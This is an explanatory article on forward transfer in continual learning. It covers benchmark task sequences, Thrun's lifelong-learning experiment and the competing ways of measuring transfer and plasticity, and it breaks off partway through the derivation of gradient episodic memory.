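# Forward transfer in continual learning: how earlier tasks speed up later ones, and why the gain can fade

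## Learning tasks one after another: the setting and its terms

Continual learning is machine learning in which one model trains on tasks one after another, with limited or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Each task is a learning problem with its own training and test data. For example, a task might be to tell five kinds of animal apart in photographs or to predict the next word of a Danish text. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on how well or how fast the model learns a later one. It is often a gain, because related tasks have something in common, but it can also be a loss. Over a long sequence, a gain can shrink or become a loss.

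### Gradient descent and the order of the data

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, picture the loss as a hilly landscape over all possible settings of the weights. The gradient gives the slope at the current spot, and gradient descent takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction, over and over. Working out the slope on the whole data set at every step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent. They take a few examples at a time, a mini-batch, and step according to those alone:

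$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \, \nabla \ell_{\text{batch}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $\nabla \ell_{\text{batch}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the mini-batch, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

The shortcut depends on shuffling. If half the examples come from task A and half from task B, in random order, a mini-batch gradient equals, on average, $\frac{1}{2}\nabla L_A + \frac{1}{2}\nabla L_B$. This is the gradient of the loss on all the examples, so the steps tend to lower the total loss. If all of A comes first and all of B afterwards, the average becomes $\nabla L_A$ in the first phase and $\nabla L_B$ in the second. The survey *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) gives the general form of this comparison. During the second phase, no part of the update depends on how the network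 does on A, so training on B may either lower or raise the loss on A.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained the same network on 20 tasks made of rotated digits, either with the data from all tasks shuffled together or with the tasks in sequence. After a single pass through the data, average test accuracy was 83% with shuffling and 53% in sequence. With five passes over each task, accuracy rose to 89% with shuffling but fell to 43% in sequence, because the network lost an average of 40 points of accuracy on a task between finishing it and reaching the end of the sequence.

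### Forgetting, transfer and the decline of learning

In *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (2023), Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues trained language models first on English and then on Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian in every possible order, with the same amount of text for each language. They measured the loss on held-out text, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. The figures below are for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion weights.

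The model's English loss was 2.79 after training on English alone, and rose to 3.89 after it was then trained on Icelandic. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, the rapid and drastic loss of earlier skills while a network learns something new. Backward transfer is the wider term for the effect of learning a new task on performance at earlier ones. It can also be positive, as when Danish followed English instead of Icelandic and the English loss fell to 2.57. Some of that improvement may be rehearsal, since about 1.3% of the Danish examples were actually English. Gogoulou and colleagues found that such contamination, together with similarity in syntax, best fitted their results.

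Of these effects, forgetting has been studied the longest. As French recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network 17 sums involving the number one, until it got all of them right, and then 17 sums involving the number two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples alternate, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), so a lack of capacity does not explain the collapse. French attributes it to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise. Forgetting and transfer are therefore hard to separate, because giving each task its own weights would stop new learning from damaging old skills but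 would also stop old skills from helping new learning. Test scores can overstate the damage, because some networks that fail every old question relearn the old material very quickly.

The same experiment shows forward transfer when models trained on earlier languages are compared with a fresh network, meaning a randomly initialised one trained only on the new task. A fresh network trained on Danish reached a loss of 2.20. With the same amount of Danish training, a model already trained on English reached 2.03, and one already trained on English and Norwegian reached 1.99, so most of the gain came from the first earlier language. Earlier training did not always help. The smallest model, with 126 million weights, reached 2.58 on Icelandic after English, slightly worse than the 2.55 of a fresh network.

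Four languages are too few to show the remaining effect, loss of plasticity. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data under a fixed training budget. In some settings it declines as training goes on, so a model might learn its five-hundredth language worse than a fresh network would. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that standard deep networks gradually lost plasticity until they learned no better than a shallow network. This differs from forgetting, because a network could keep every old skill and still be unable to learn a new one.

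Loss of plasticity overlaps with forward transfer. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes it as forward interference, harm that earlier learning does to later learning. Comparing a trained network with a fresh one measures the net effect of that harm and any help from earlier learning. The same essay gives a reason to be cautious about old results: much of the classic evidence comes from small networks, while large language models go through several very different stages of training, which would not work if forgetting and loss of plasticity were severe at that scale. This is inferred from the success of the training pipelines, without measuring either effect, but wider networks and pretrained ones do forget less in direct tests.

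### Neighbouring kinds of learning

Several other fields also transfer knowledge between tasks. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) distinguishes them by what data the learner has and which tasks it is tested on at the end.

Ordinary transfer learning has one source task and one target task, and only performance on the target matters. For example, if someone adapts an English model to Danish and will use it only in Danish, the whole aim is forward transfer, and it doesn't matter if the model forgets English. A continual learner keeps getting new tasks and is tested on all the tasks so far.

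In multitask learning, the data of all tasks are available together and the model trains on the mixture, as when English, Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian texts are shuffled together. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) observe in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* that continual learning would become multitask learning if the learner could store every example it had seen. Researchers often treat the multitask result as the upper limit for a continual learner, but the evidence is mixed. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Massively Multilingual Continual Learning* (2023), one model for all languages did best throughout, and on one data set it beat separate single-language models by 10 points of F1, a standard accuracy score. In Gogoulou and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the single-language models usually ended with a lower loss than the mixed one. The mixed model's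 105,000 training steps were divided among the languages, while each single-language model trained for 35,000 steps on its one language.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses a large collection of tasks to find a procedure that can learn new tasks from a few examples. This goal is close to forward transfer, but in meta-learning the whole collection is available from the start, and the learner can revisit any part of it and is tested only on new tasks. A continual learner has to come to learn faster as a by-product of learning whatever tasks it meets, in the order it meets them.

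### Three standard test sequences

Most experiments on transfer in deep networks use task sequences that researchers make by splitting or altering a familiar image dataset. Two of these sequences start from MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

In Permuted MNIST, each task rearranges the pixels of every image according to its own fixed random pattern. The rearranged digits look like noise to a person. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) note in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that each task is exactly as hard as the original for a fully connected network, which has no built-in notion of which pixels are neighbours. Successive tasks share the ten labels and the way pen strokes make up a digit, but not where the strokes appear.

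Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, compared relearning a task with scrambled pixels to learning Italian after Spanish. The learner can keep the grammar and learn new words for it, so a network should be able to keep its upper layers and relearn only the mapping from pixels to strokes. Their networks did not seem to do this. The first-layer weights hardly changed between tasks, which suggested that the upper layers had changed to fit the scrambled input.

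Later measurements are compatible with what Goodfellow and colleagues saw, though they can seem to contradict it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a training method that slows changes to weights on which old tasks depend, and found that the network used many of the same weights near the output for two permuted tasks. Zenke and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), saw a similar overlap in the second hidden layer of a network trained without such protection, and took it as the likely cause of forgetting. This overlap shows that the same weights matter to both tasks, but not that they serve the same function in each. Permuted MNIST is therefore still unlikely to show large forward transfer.

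Rotated MNIST turns all the digits in a task by the same angle. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used 20 tasks with angles between 0 and 180 degrees. A 2025 replication study with the same title as Kirkpatrick's paper, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used ten tasks in steps of 10 degrees. Successive tasks can be nearly the same, so a network that reads digits at 20 degrees should read many of them at 30 before any further training. Tasks have less in common as their angles move apart, and they can conflict when the difference nears 180 degrees, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9 but is still labeled 6.

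Split CIFAR-100 divides a collection of small colour photographs, with 100 classes of object, into 20 tasks of five classes each, with no class in more than one task. The tasks have different sets of answers but use the same kind of picture, so they share the edges, textures and shapes that help to recognise almost anything. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave the network a separate final layer for each task and told it which task a test image belonged to. Van de Ven and colleagues remark that with this information one could also train a separate network for every task and have no forgetting. A single network is therefore worth using only if it saves resources or transfers something between tasks.

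The experimenter chooses all these boundaries, and the choice affects the results. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate another whose weights drifted slowly along a fixed path. They then divided the same path into more or fewer tasks while keeping total computation constant. With more tasks, the network better retained the stretches of the path that were similar to the final task, but retained dissimilar stretches less well. The experiment measured only retention, but forward transfer also compares one task with the next, so any measurement of it depends on how the data is divided as well as on the training method.

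### Thrun's question

In the conference paper *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, Thrun (1995) asked whether earlier tasks make later ones easier. The paper began with the observation that people often generalise correctly from a single example. Someone learning to drive brings years of experience with motor skills, traffic and language to the first lesson, whereas the standard learning algorithms of the time learned each problem from scratch.

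The test was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses in camera images. Some methods used only pictures of those two objects. Others could also use 100 images of each of five earlier objects: a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a coke can and a book. From these earlier images, a method could learn which differences between pictures do not matter, such as a change of angle, size or lighting. They could not serve as extra training examples of either test object, because none showed a shoe or sunglasses.

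In one of Thrun's methods, a network learned this directly from pairs of images, at least one of which showed a given earlier object. It learned to output 1 if both images showed the object and 0 if only one did. This produced a measure of similarity that could compare any new picture with the one known picture of the shoe. Another method trained an ordinary network on the new task and used the similarity measure to estimate how that network's output should change when the image changed slightly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

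| Method | Uses the earlier objects | Accuracy, one image of each new object | Accuracy, 20 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | no | 60.4% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | no | 59.7% | 88.4% |
| One network trained on all objects together | yes | 62.1% | not reported |
| Learned similarity measure | yes | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| Network guided by the similarity measure | yes | 74.8% | 90.8% |

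With one image of each object, the earlier tasks added about 15 points. With 20 examples, the guided network led the ordinary one by only 2.4 points, because the new task's own data already provided most of the useful information that the old objects could add. The network that trained on all the objects together gained very little, so access to old data was not enough by itself.

Thrun called the setting lifelong learning, but his learners, unlike continual learners, kept every image of the five earlier objects and could train on all of them at once before learning the shoe. Forgetting was therefore not a problem, and there was only one new task to learn. His experiment did not test whether the gain would survive once the old images were gone, or last through a hundred more objects.

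## What counts as forward transfer and how it is measured

In Thrun's experiment, the earlier objects helped much more after one image than after 20 examples, so the size of the gain depended on when he measured it. In continual learning, the choice of when to measure can also change the gain's sign, because researchers use "forward transfer" for several different quantities. An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. A network that has already learned several tasks trains on a new task with ten classes, and a fresh network trains on the same data for the same number of steps.

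| Accuracy on the new task (invented numbers) | Network with earlier tasks | Fresh network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training on it | 0.11 | 0.10 | +0.01 |
| Average over the first mini-batches | 0.55 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| After all the training | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.02 |

The rows measure different effects of the earlier tasks. These tasks made almost no difference to the network's starting performance, which was about chance. They helped it learn much faster than the fresh network but left its final performance slightly lower.

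### Accuracy before training on the task

Many papers still use the definition that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in 2017. After each task they tested the network on all $T$ tasks, including those it had not yet learned. The results form a matrix $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the test accuracy on task $j$ after the network has finished training on task $i$. With three tasks it looks like this:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} R_{1,1} & R_{1,2} & R_{1,3} \\ R_{2,1} & R_{2,2} & R_{2,3} \\ R_{3,1} & R_{3,2} & R_{3,3} \end{pmatrix}$$

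Each row is a moment in training and each column is a task. The diagonal holds the accuracy on each task just after training on it. The entries below the diagonal show how well the network remembers old tasks, and those above it are zero-shot accuracies, meaning accuracy on a task before any training on it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined forward transfer (FWT) and backward transfer (BWT) as

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - \bar{b}_i\right) \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

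Here $\bar{b}_i$ is the accuracy of the randomly initialised network on task $i$. With three tasks, forward transfer is the average of $R_{1,2} - \bar{b}_2$ and $R_{2,3} - \bar{b}_3$. It compares zero-shot accuracy on each later task, just before training on it, with chance accuracy. In the invented run, forward transfer is 0.11 − 0.10 = +0.01.

Díaz-Rodríguez, Lomonaco and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, introduced a variant that leaves out the chance baseline and averages every entry above the diagonal:

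$$\text{FWT} = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i<j} R_{i,j}$$

*FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on recognising malware, still defines forward transfer this way. Under this definition, a network that has learned nothing useful scores at chance instead of zero. Chance is 0.10 with ten classes and 0.50 with two, so scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, and a positive score is not evidence of a gain.

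Kumar, Chatterjee and Rai (2019), in *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning*, applied the variant to five training methods on Permuted MNIST. The methods' final average accuracy ranged from 90.1% to 98.2%, but all five had a forward transfer of 0.1, which is chance accuracy for ten digits. Kumar and colleagues called the metric "not very useful here".

Subtracting chance would have turned those five scores into five zeros, which are no more informative. Kumar and colleagues gave each task its own final layer, which has random weights before training on that task begins. Any set of random weights is as likely as the same set with two outputs swapped, so averaged over many random layers, the network gives each of $C$ classes as its answer to a given image with probability $1/C$. Its expected zero-shot accuracy is therefore at chance, however useful its features (the values it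 computes from an image before the final layer) are for the next task.

If all classes share one final layer, the score can even be negative. Training on the old classes teaches the network never to predict a class it has not seen, so its accuracy on a task of new classes falls to about zero, which is below chance. This drop doesn't measure the quality of the features either.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) concludes that transfer in this sense is impossible when tasks have distinct classes. The score can be relevant if the classes stay the same and only the inputs change, as long as the change is not too disruptive, as in Rotated MNIST but not Permuted MNIST.

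Lopez-Paz and Ranzato wrote that if the network receives only a task's number, "one cannot expect significant positive forward transfer", and they concentrated on reducing forgetting. A richer description of the task can help. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned about feather colours and beak shapes from earlier birds. Told that a new class has yellow feathers and a red beak, it could recognise the class without a labelled example. Most of the standard sequences provide no such descriptions. On Split CIFAR-100, a zero-shot score near zero does not show whether the earlier tasks make the new one easier to learn.

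### Accuracy after training on the task

Another common definition uses the diagonal of the matrix. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, define forward transfer as

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i,i} - R_i^{\text{ind}}\right)$$

where $R_i^{\text{ind}}$ is the final accuracy of an independent network trained only on task $i$. In the invented run this gives 0.80 − 0.82 = −0.02.

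This measure can detect transfer between tasks with different classes because the network has trained on the new labels before it is tested. Pan and colleagues trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, another collection of small photographs, and then on five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Each task had its own final layer, so zero-shot accuracy would have been uninformative. Their training method, which keeps the network's outputs on a few stored examples close to their earlier values, scored +6.1 percentage points. Elastic weight consolidation, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method of protecting important weights, scored +0.17, with an uncertainty of 0.9.

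The same method from Pan and colleagues scored −0.07 on a sequence of five tasks that each required the network to tell two handwritten digits apart. Its average accuracy was 99.0%, so earlier tasks could have added very little. Comparisons of final accuracy generally have this weakness. If a task comes with enough data and training time for a fresh network to reach the best accuracy the architecture allows, every competent learner reaches about the same accuracy, and the difference is close to zero even if earlier tasks sped up learning. In the invented run, the network with earlier tasks scored −0.02, but someone with only a few labelled images would much prefer it.

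*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an "immediate adaptation gain", the accuracy on a task after training on it minus the accuracy just before. This measures the improvement from the new task's own data, not from earlier tasks. In the invented run it would be 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the fresh network. If earlier tasks raise the starting accuracy and leave the final accuracy unchanged, the adaptation gain falls even though transfer has increased. The paper uses the gain as a diagnostic alongside the zero-shot measure and does not call it transfer.

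### Speed of learning

Researchers who want to know whether a network learns faster have to test it during training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato pointed out that testing more often adds rows to the matrix $R$, until each column is a learning curve, the accuracy on one task as training proceeds. Chaudhry and colleagues summarised the beginning of that curve in a number called the learning curve area (LCA):

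$$Z_b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} a_{k,b,k} \qquad \text{LCA}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta+1}\sum_{b=0}^{\beta} Z_b$$

In this formula, $a_{k,b,k}$ is the test accuracy on task $k$ after the network has trained on $b$ mini-batches of that task. $Z_b$ is the average of this accuracy over all $T$ tasks, and $\text{LCA}_\beta$ is the average of $Z_b$ from $b = 0$ to $b = \beta$. Chaudhry and colleagues recommend a small $\beta$ because they are interested in learning from few examples. If two networks reach the same final accuracy, the one that gets there sooner has the larger area under its learning curve.

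With $\beta = 0$, only the accuracy before training counts. Chaudhry and colleagues describe $\text{LCA}_0$ as the same as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer. This is not quite right, because $\text{LCA}_0$ subtracts no baseline and includes the first task, which has no predecessors. For the new task in the invented run, $\text{LCA}_0$ would be 0.11, while forward transfer would be 0.01.

The missing baseline matters just as much at larger $\beta$. The network with earlier tasks has an area of 0.55, but a fresh network with a better architecture or learning rate might have 0.55 too. *NeuMoSync* (2026) argues that the area mixes a model's intrinsic learning ability with what it gains from earlier knowledge. To separate them, it subtracts, at each training step, the accuracy that the same kind of model reaches from scratch after the same number of steps. In the invented run, subtracting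 0.40 for intrinsic speed from the area of 0.55 leaves 0.15 for transfer.

The name "knowledge transfer gain" is somewhat imprecise for the remaining 0.15, because any loss of plasticity has already been subtracted from it. For example, the network's features might add 0.25 and its reduced ability to change its weights might subtract 0.10.

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, built a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as closing a tap or pushing an object past a wall. The robot learns each by trial and error over a million steps, and they measure forward transfer to task $i$ as

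$$\text{FT}_i = \frac{\text{AUC}_i - \text{AUC}_i^b}{1 - \text{AUC}_i^b} \qquad \text{AUC}_i = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{(i-1)\Delta}^{i\Delta} p_i(t)\,dt$$

The success rate on task $i$ at time $t$ is $p_i(t)$, a number between 0 and 1, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps per task. $\text{AUC}_i$ (area under the curve) is the average success rate on task $i$ over the $\Delta$ steps of training on it. $\text{AUC}_i^b$ is the same average for a reference run in which a fresh network learns only that task.

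The denominator is the largest possible improvement. A score of 1 would mean that the robot succeeded from the first step, 0 means that the earlier tasks had no net effect, and a negative score means that they did harm. A robot that had learned to place an object on a shelf scored 0.10 when it then learned to pull out a peg. The formula gives 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 for the average over the first mini-batches in the invented run.

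*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that learn a series of video games, normalises differently, dividing the difference by the reference run's own area. In the invented run, that gives 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. *ARROW* also rescales all scores beforehand so that an untrained agent scores zero. Here, that would remove the 0.10 of chance accuracy from the denominator and raise the result to 0.50.

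The choice of formula can change the sign of an average over several tasks, not just its scale. Suppose, in another invented example, that earlier learning raises the average success rate on a hard task from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers it on an easy task from 0.90 to 0.70, and that an untrained robot never succeeds at either. Wołczyk and colleagues' formula gives +0.05 for the hard task and −2 for the easy one, an average of about −0.97, because dividing by the possible improvement gives great weight to losses on easy tasks. Alyahya and colleagues' formula gives +1 and −0.22, an average of +0.39, because dividing by the reference area gives great weight to small gains on tasks that a fresh network hardly learns. Wołczyk and colleagues' score is also undefined if the reference run always succeeds, so they left out such trivial tasks. The plain difference, which averages −0.075 here, avoids these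 problems but doesn't account for how much improvement was possible.

The result also depends on the length of the measured period. Chaudhry and colleagues average over the first few mini-batches, while Wołczyk and colleagues average over all the training on a task. In the original invented run, the first mini-batches might make up a tenth of the training, with the network with earlier tasks averaging 0.78 over the rest and the fresh one 0.80. The averages over the whole period would then be 0.757 and 0.760, so the gain of 0.15 over the first mini-batches would become a loss of 0.003.

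Another way to measure forward transfer is to count the training a model needs to reach a fixed accuracy. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) divides the number of passes through the data that a language model needs to reach 90% accuracy at one stage of a reasoning task by the number it needs at the next stage. A ratio of 1 means no transfer, and a ratio far above 1 means strong transfer. The ratio is easy to interpret, since 3 means the model learned three times as fast. However, it is undefined if the model never reaches the threshold, and in the invented run neither network reaches 90%. The comparison is also fair only if the two stages are equally hard.

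### Learning on a copy of the model

Many methods for reducing forgetting, including elastic weight consolidation, restrict how the network can change. A restricted network often learns a new task more slowly, and reaches a lower final accuracy, than an unrestricted one, even if its features suit the new task well. Any measurement taken while the restricted network learns therefore combines the benefit of its earlier knowledge with the harm the restriction does to learning.

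The restriction distorts backward transfer (BWT) in the opposite direction. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* notes that a method that restrains learning on the current task may have high BWT but low final accuracy. The BWT formula subtracts $R_{i,i}$, the accuracy on task $i$ just after training on it, so if the network never learned the task well, its accuracy can't fall much afterward.

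A negative score can have several causes. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, uses the same kind of formula as Pan and colleagues and interprets negative values as plasticity loss. But the −0.02 in the invented run might instead come from a restriction in the training method, or from features that steered the network towards a slightly worse solution. Finding out would require training the same network on the new task without the restriction.

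Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, argue that forward transfer should not depend on the restriction. They object that most earlier work measured it after the learner had made restricted updates on the new task. This is true of Wołczyk and colleagues' measure. Chen and colleagues also cite Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure as an example, but the objection doesn't apply to it because it uses the accuracy before any such update.

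Their alternative is k-shot linear probing. After the network has finished task $j$, they freeze its features, which they write as $\Phi_j$. They then take $k$ labelled images per class from the next task and train a temporary final layer on them, a linear classifier $\hat{\Theta}$. Its accuracy on the test images of task $j+1$ is $\text{Fwt}^k_j$, and the overall score for a sequence of $T$ tasks is

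$$\text{AvgFwt}^k = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\text{Fwt}^k_j$$

They then discard the temporary layer and train the network on the new task as the method prescribes. On most of their benchmarks, $k$ was 5, 10, 20 or 100. On Split CIFAR-100, with five classes per task, the smallest probe used 25 images.

The probe works even when zero-shot accuracy stays at chance, because its temporary layer learns the new labels. Kumar and colleagues had suggested something similar after finding five identical scores. Because the probe uses so few images, it also avoids the problem that all learners end up with the same performance when data are abundant. Using this measure, Chen and colleagues found that networks that forget less tend to have more useful features.

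Linear probing also has limits. The score is a raw accuracy, and a linear classifier can do better than chance even on the features of a random network, so a good score alone does not show a gain from earlier tasks. The score is suited to comparing methods on the same task sequence, or one could subtract the score of a fresh network's features. Because the features are frozen, the probe also cannot detect whether the network can still change them. A network might have excellent features for the next task but be almost incapable of learning better ones. Chen and colleagues mention that one could train the whole copy of the network instead of only a new final layer, and this would test both the existing features and the network's ability to improve them.

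In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) train language models on eight languages in turn, from English to Russian, and then repeat the cycle with fresh text. Each language gets 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per cycle. After every cycle, they copy the model and train the whole copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is not part of the cycle. They then discard the copy, and the original continues without having seen any Vietnamese. A held-out task used in this way is called a probe task.

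During the Vietnamese training they measure the loss on separate Vietnamese text every 95 steps, about a hundred times in all, and take the area under this curve. Lower is better, since it means that the loss fell sooner or further. They report the area after cycle $k$ as a percentage change from the area after the first cycle:

$$100 \times \left(\frac{\text{AUC}_k}{\text{AUC}_1} - 1\right)$$

If a model learns its fortieth task more slowly than its tenth, it may have lost plasticity, or the fortieth task may just be harder. The repeated probe avoids this ambiguity by using Vietnamese every time, which keeps the difficulty constant. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose Vietnamese to keep transfer low, because it is unlike the other eight languages. In their larger models, the area fell at first but eventually rose.

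These percentages look small partly because both areas include loss that no language model could avoid, since nobody can predict every next word. A 1% change in the whole area is therefore a larger share of the part that better learning could have removed.

### A fresh network or the model's own past

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare a model with its own earlier state, whereas Pan, Wołczyk and their colleagues compare it with a fresh network. Comparing a model with its earlier state shows whether its ability to learn is improving or declining. Someone deciding whether to continue with an old model or start a new one needs the comparison with a fresh network instead.

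*ConTinTin* (2022), a study of language models that learn tasks from written instructions, uses the model's own past in its definition of forward transfer. Let $M_k(t)$ be the score on task $t$ when it is the $k$-th task the model learns. The measure is the average of

$$M_{k+i}(t) - M_k(t)$$

over many choices of $t$ and of the tasks that precede it. It gives the benefit of $i$ additional earlier tasks. The Danish results of Gogoulou and colleagues illustrate the difference between the baselines with real data. The model that had already learned English and Norwegian ended with a loss 0.21 lower than a fresh network's, but only 0.04 lower than that of the model that had learned English alone.

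Here the earlier languages helped, whichever baseline is used. Over a long sequence, the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose the invented run continues, and at several points a copy of the network trains on the same ten-class task. A fresh network averages 0.40 on this task over the first mini-batches.

| Tasks learned before the test (invented numbers) | Average over the first mini-batches | Compared with its own state after 5 tasks | Compared with a fresh network |
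|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 50 | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| 500 | 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

After 50 tasks the network is in decline but still learns much faster than a fresh one. A report needs both numbers, because the −0.05 alone might lead someone to discard a useful model and the +0.15 alone would hide the decline. Starting again becomes the better choice somewhere between 50 and 500 tasks. A network can also improve on its own past while still learning worse than a fresh one, as this one would if the first few tasks had left it at 0.30 and later ones had raised it to 0.35.

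For the same reason, a positive percentage in Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' measure means that a model learns Vietnamese less well than it did after one cycle. After that cycle, the model had already trained on 40 billion tokens in eight languages, so the baseline includes any effect of that training on its Vietnamese. The percentage therefore does not show whether the model has become worse than a fresh network.

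For a fair comparison, the fresh network should have the same architecture, data and number of training steps as the continually trained one, but its training settings should suit a network starting from random weights. If researchers choose a learning rate for the long sequence that is too low for the fresh network, the fresh network will learn slowly and the earlier tasks will appear more helpful than they are. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on such settings.

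Pretrained models make it less clear what the baseline should be. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), another study of models that control robots, observes that pretraining often lets these models succeed at tasks before any continual training. It therefore uses the pretrained model's zero-shot success rate as the baseline, and the study of small language models does the same with accuracy. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) keeps Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula but lets the baseline be "an untrained or reference model", so two papers could apply the same formula to the same model and subtract very different numbers.

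*KeepLoRA* (2026) defines its "Transfer" score for a task as the average accuracy on that task after each of the tasks before it, without subtracting a baseline. The paper treats this score as a measure of forward stability, which is closer to remembering than to learning. Suppose a pretrained model has a zero-shot accuracy of 0.60 on a ten-class task, which falls to 0.58 after the model learns one other task. The *KeepLoRA* score is then 0.58. Subtracting the accuracy of a randomly initialised network (0.10) gives +0.48, nearly all of it due to pretraining. Subtracting the pretrained model's accuracy instead gives −0.02, which is the effect of the one task learned in between.

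## Gradient episodic memory: how it works and what transfer it found

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed their transfer scores together with a training method, gradient episodic memory (GEM). GEM keeps a few examples from every earlier task and uses them to check each step of training on the new task. If a step would raise the loss on an earlier task's examples, GEM replaces it with the nearest step that would not. GEM was meant to prevent forgetting, but they also measured forward transfer and found that most of it was close to zero.

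### How GEM changes a training step

The stored examples make up the episodic memory. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide its fixed capacity equally among the tasks and fill each task's share with the last examples the network saw from it. In their main experiments, the memory held 5,120 examples for 20 tasks, or 256 per task. Because the tasks were small, this was a quarter of the training data for a digit task and a tenth for a CIFAR-100 task.

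One obvious use of these examples is replay, which mixes them into the new training data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected it because they expected the network to overfit, fitting the few stored examples without keeping the skill they stand for. Another option was to hold the network's outputs on the stored examples fixed, but then later learning could never improve an old task. GEM instead treats the loss on the stored examples as a limit. It may fall, but it may not rise:

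$$\text{minimise } \ell(\theta; \text{new data}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(\theta; M_k) \le \ell(\theta_{t-1}; M_k) \ \text{ for every } k < t$$

Here $t$ is the new task, $M_k$ is the memory of earlier task $k$, and $\theta_{t-1}$ is the set of weights at the end of the previous task.

Checking this limit directly would mean keeping a copy of the old network. GEM avoids the copy by requiring that no single step raises the loss on any memory, since a loss that never rises cannot end up higher than it began. Gradients make this easy to test. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the new mini-batch and $g_k$ the gradient of the loss on memory $M_k$. If the weights change by $-\alpha z$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the loss on $M_k$ changes by about

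$$-\alpha \langle g_k, z \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. It is negative when the vectors point more than 90 degrees apart, and then the step $z$ raises the old task's loss. The estimate holds for small steps, and it protects an old task only as well as the stored examples represent that task.

A training step in GEM then goes as follows:

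1. Compute $g$ on the new mini-batch.
2. Compute one gradient $g_k$ for each earlier task, using its stored examples.
3. Take the inner product of $g$ with every $g_k$. If none is negative, use $g$ unchanged.
4. If any is negative, replace $g$ with the closest vector $z$ that has no negative inner product with any $g_k$, and use that.

The replacement in the last step is the solution of

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - z \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle z, g_k \rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k < t$$

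This is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Its size makes it hard to solve, because $z$ has one entry per weight and the network for CIFAR-100 had 1,109,240 weights. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore solve the dual problem, which has one variable per past task, so at most 19 in their experiments.

To derive it, let $G$ be the matrix whose rows are the memory gradients $g_1, \dots, g_{t-1}$, and attach to each constraint a multiplier $v_k \ge 0$. The Lagrangian, which combines the objective and the constraints, is

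$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - g \rVert^2 - v^\top G z$$

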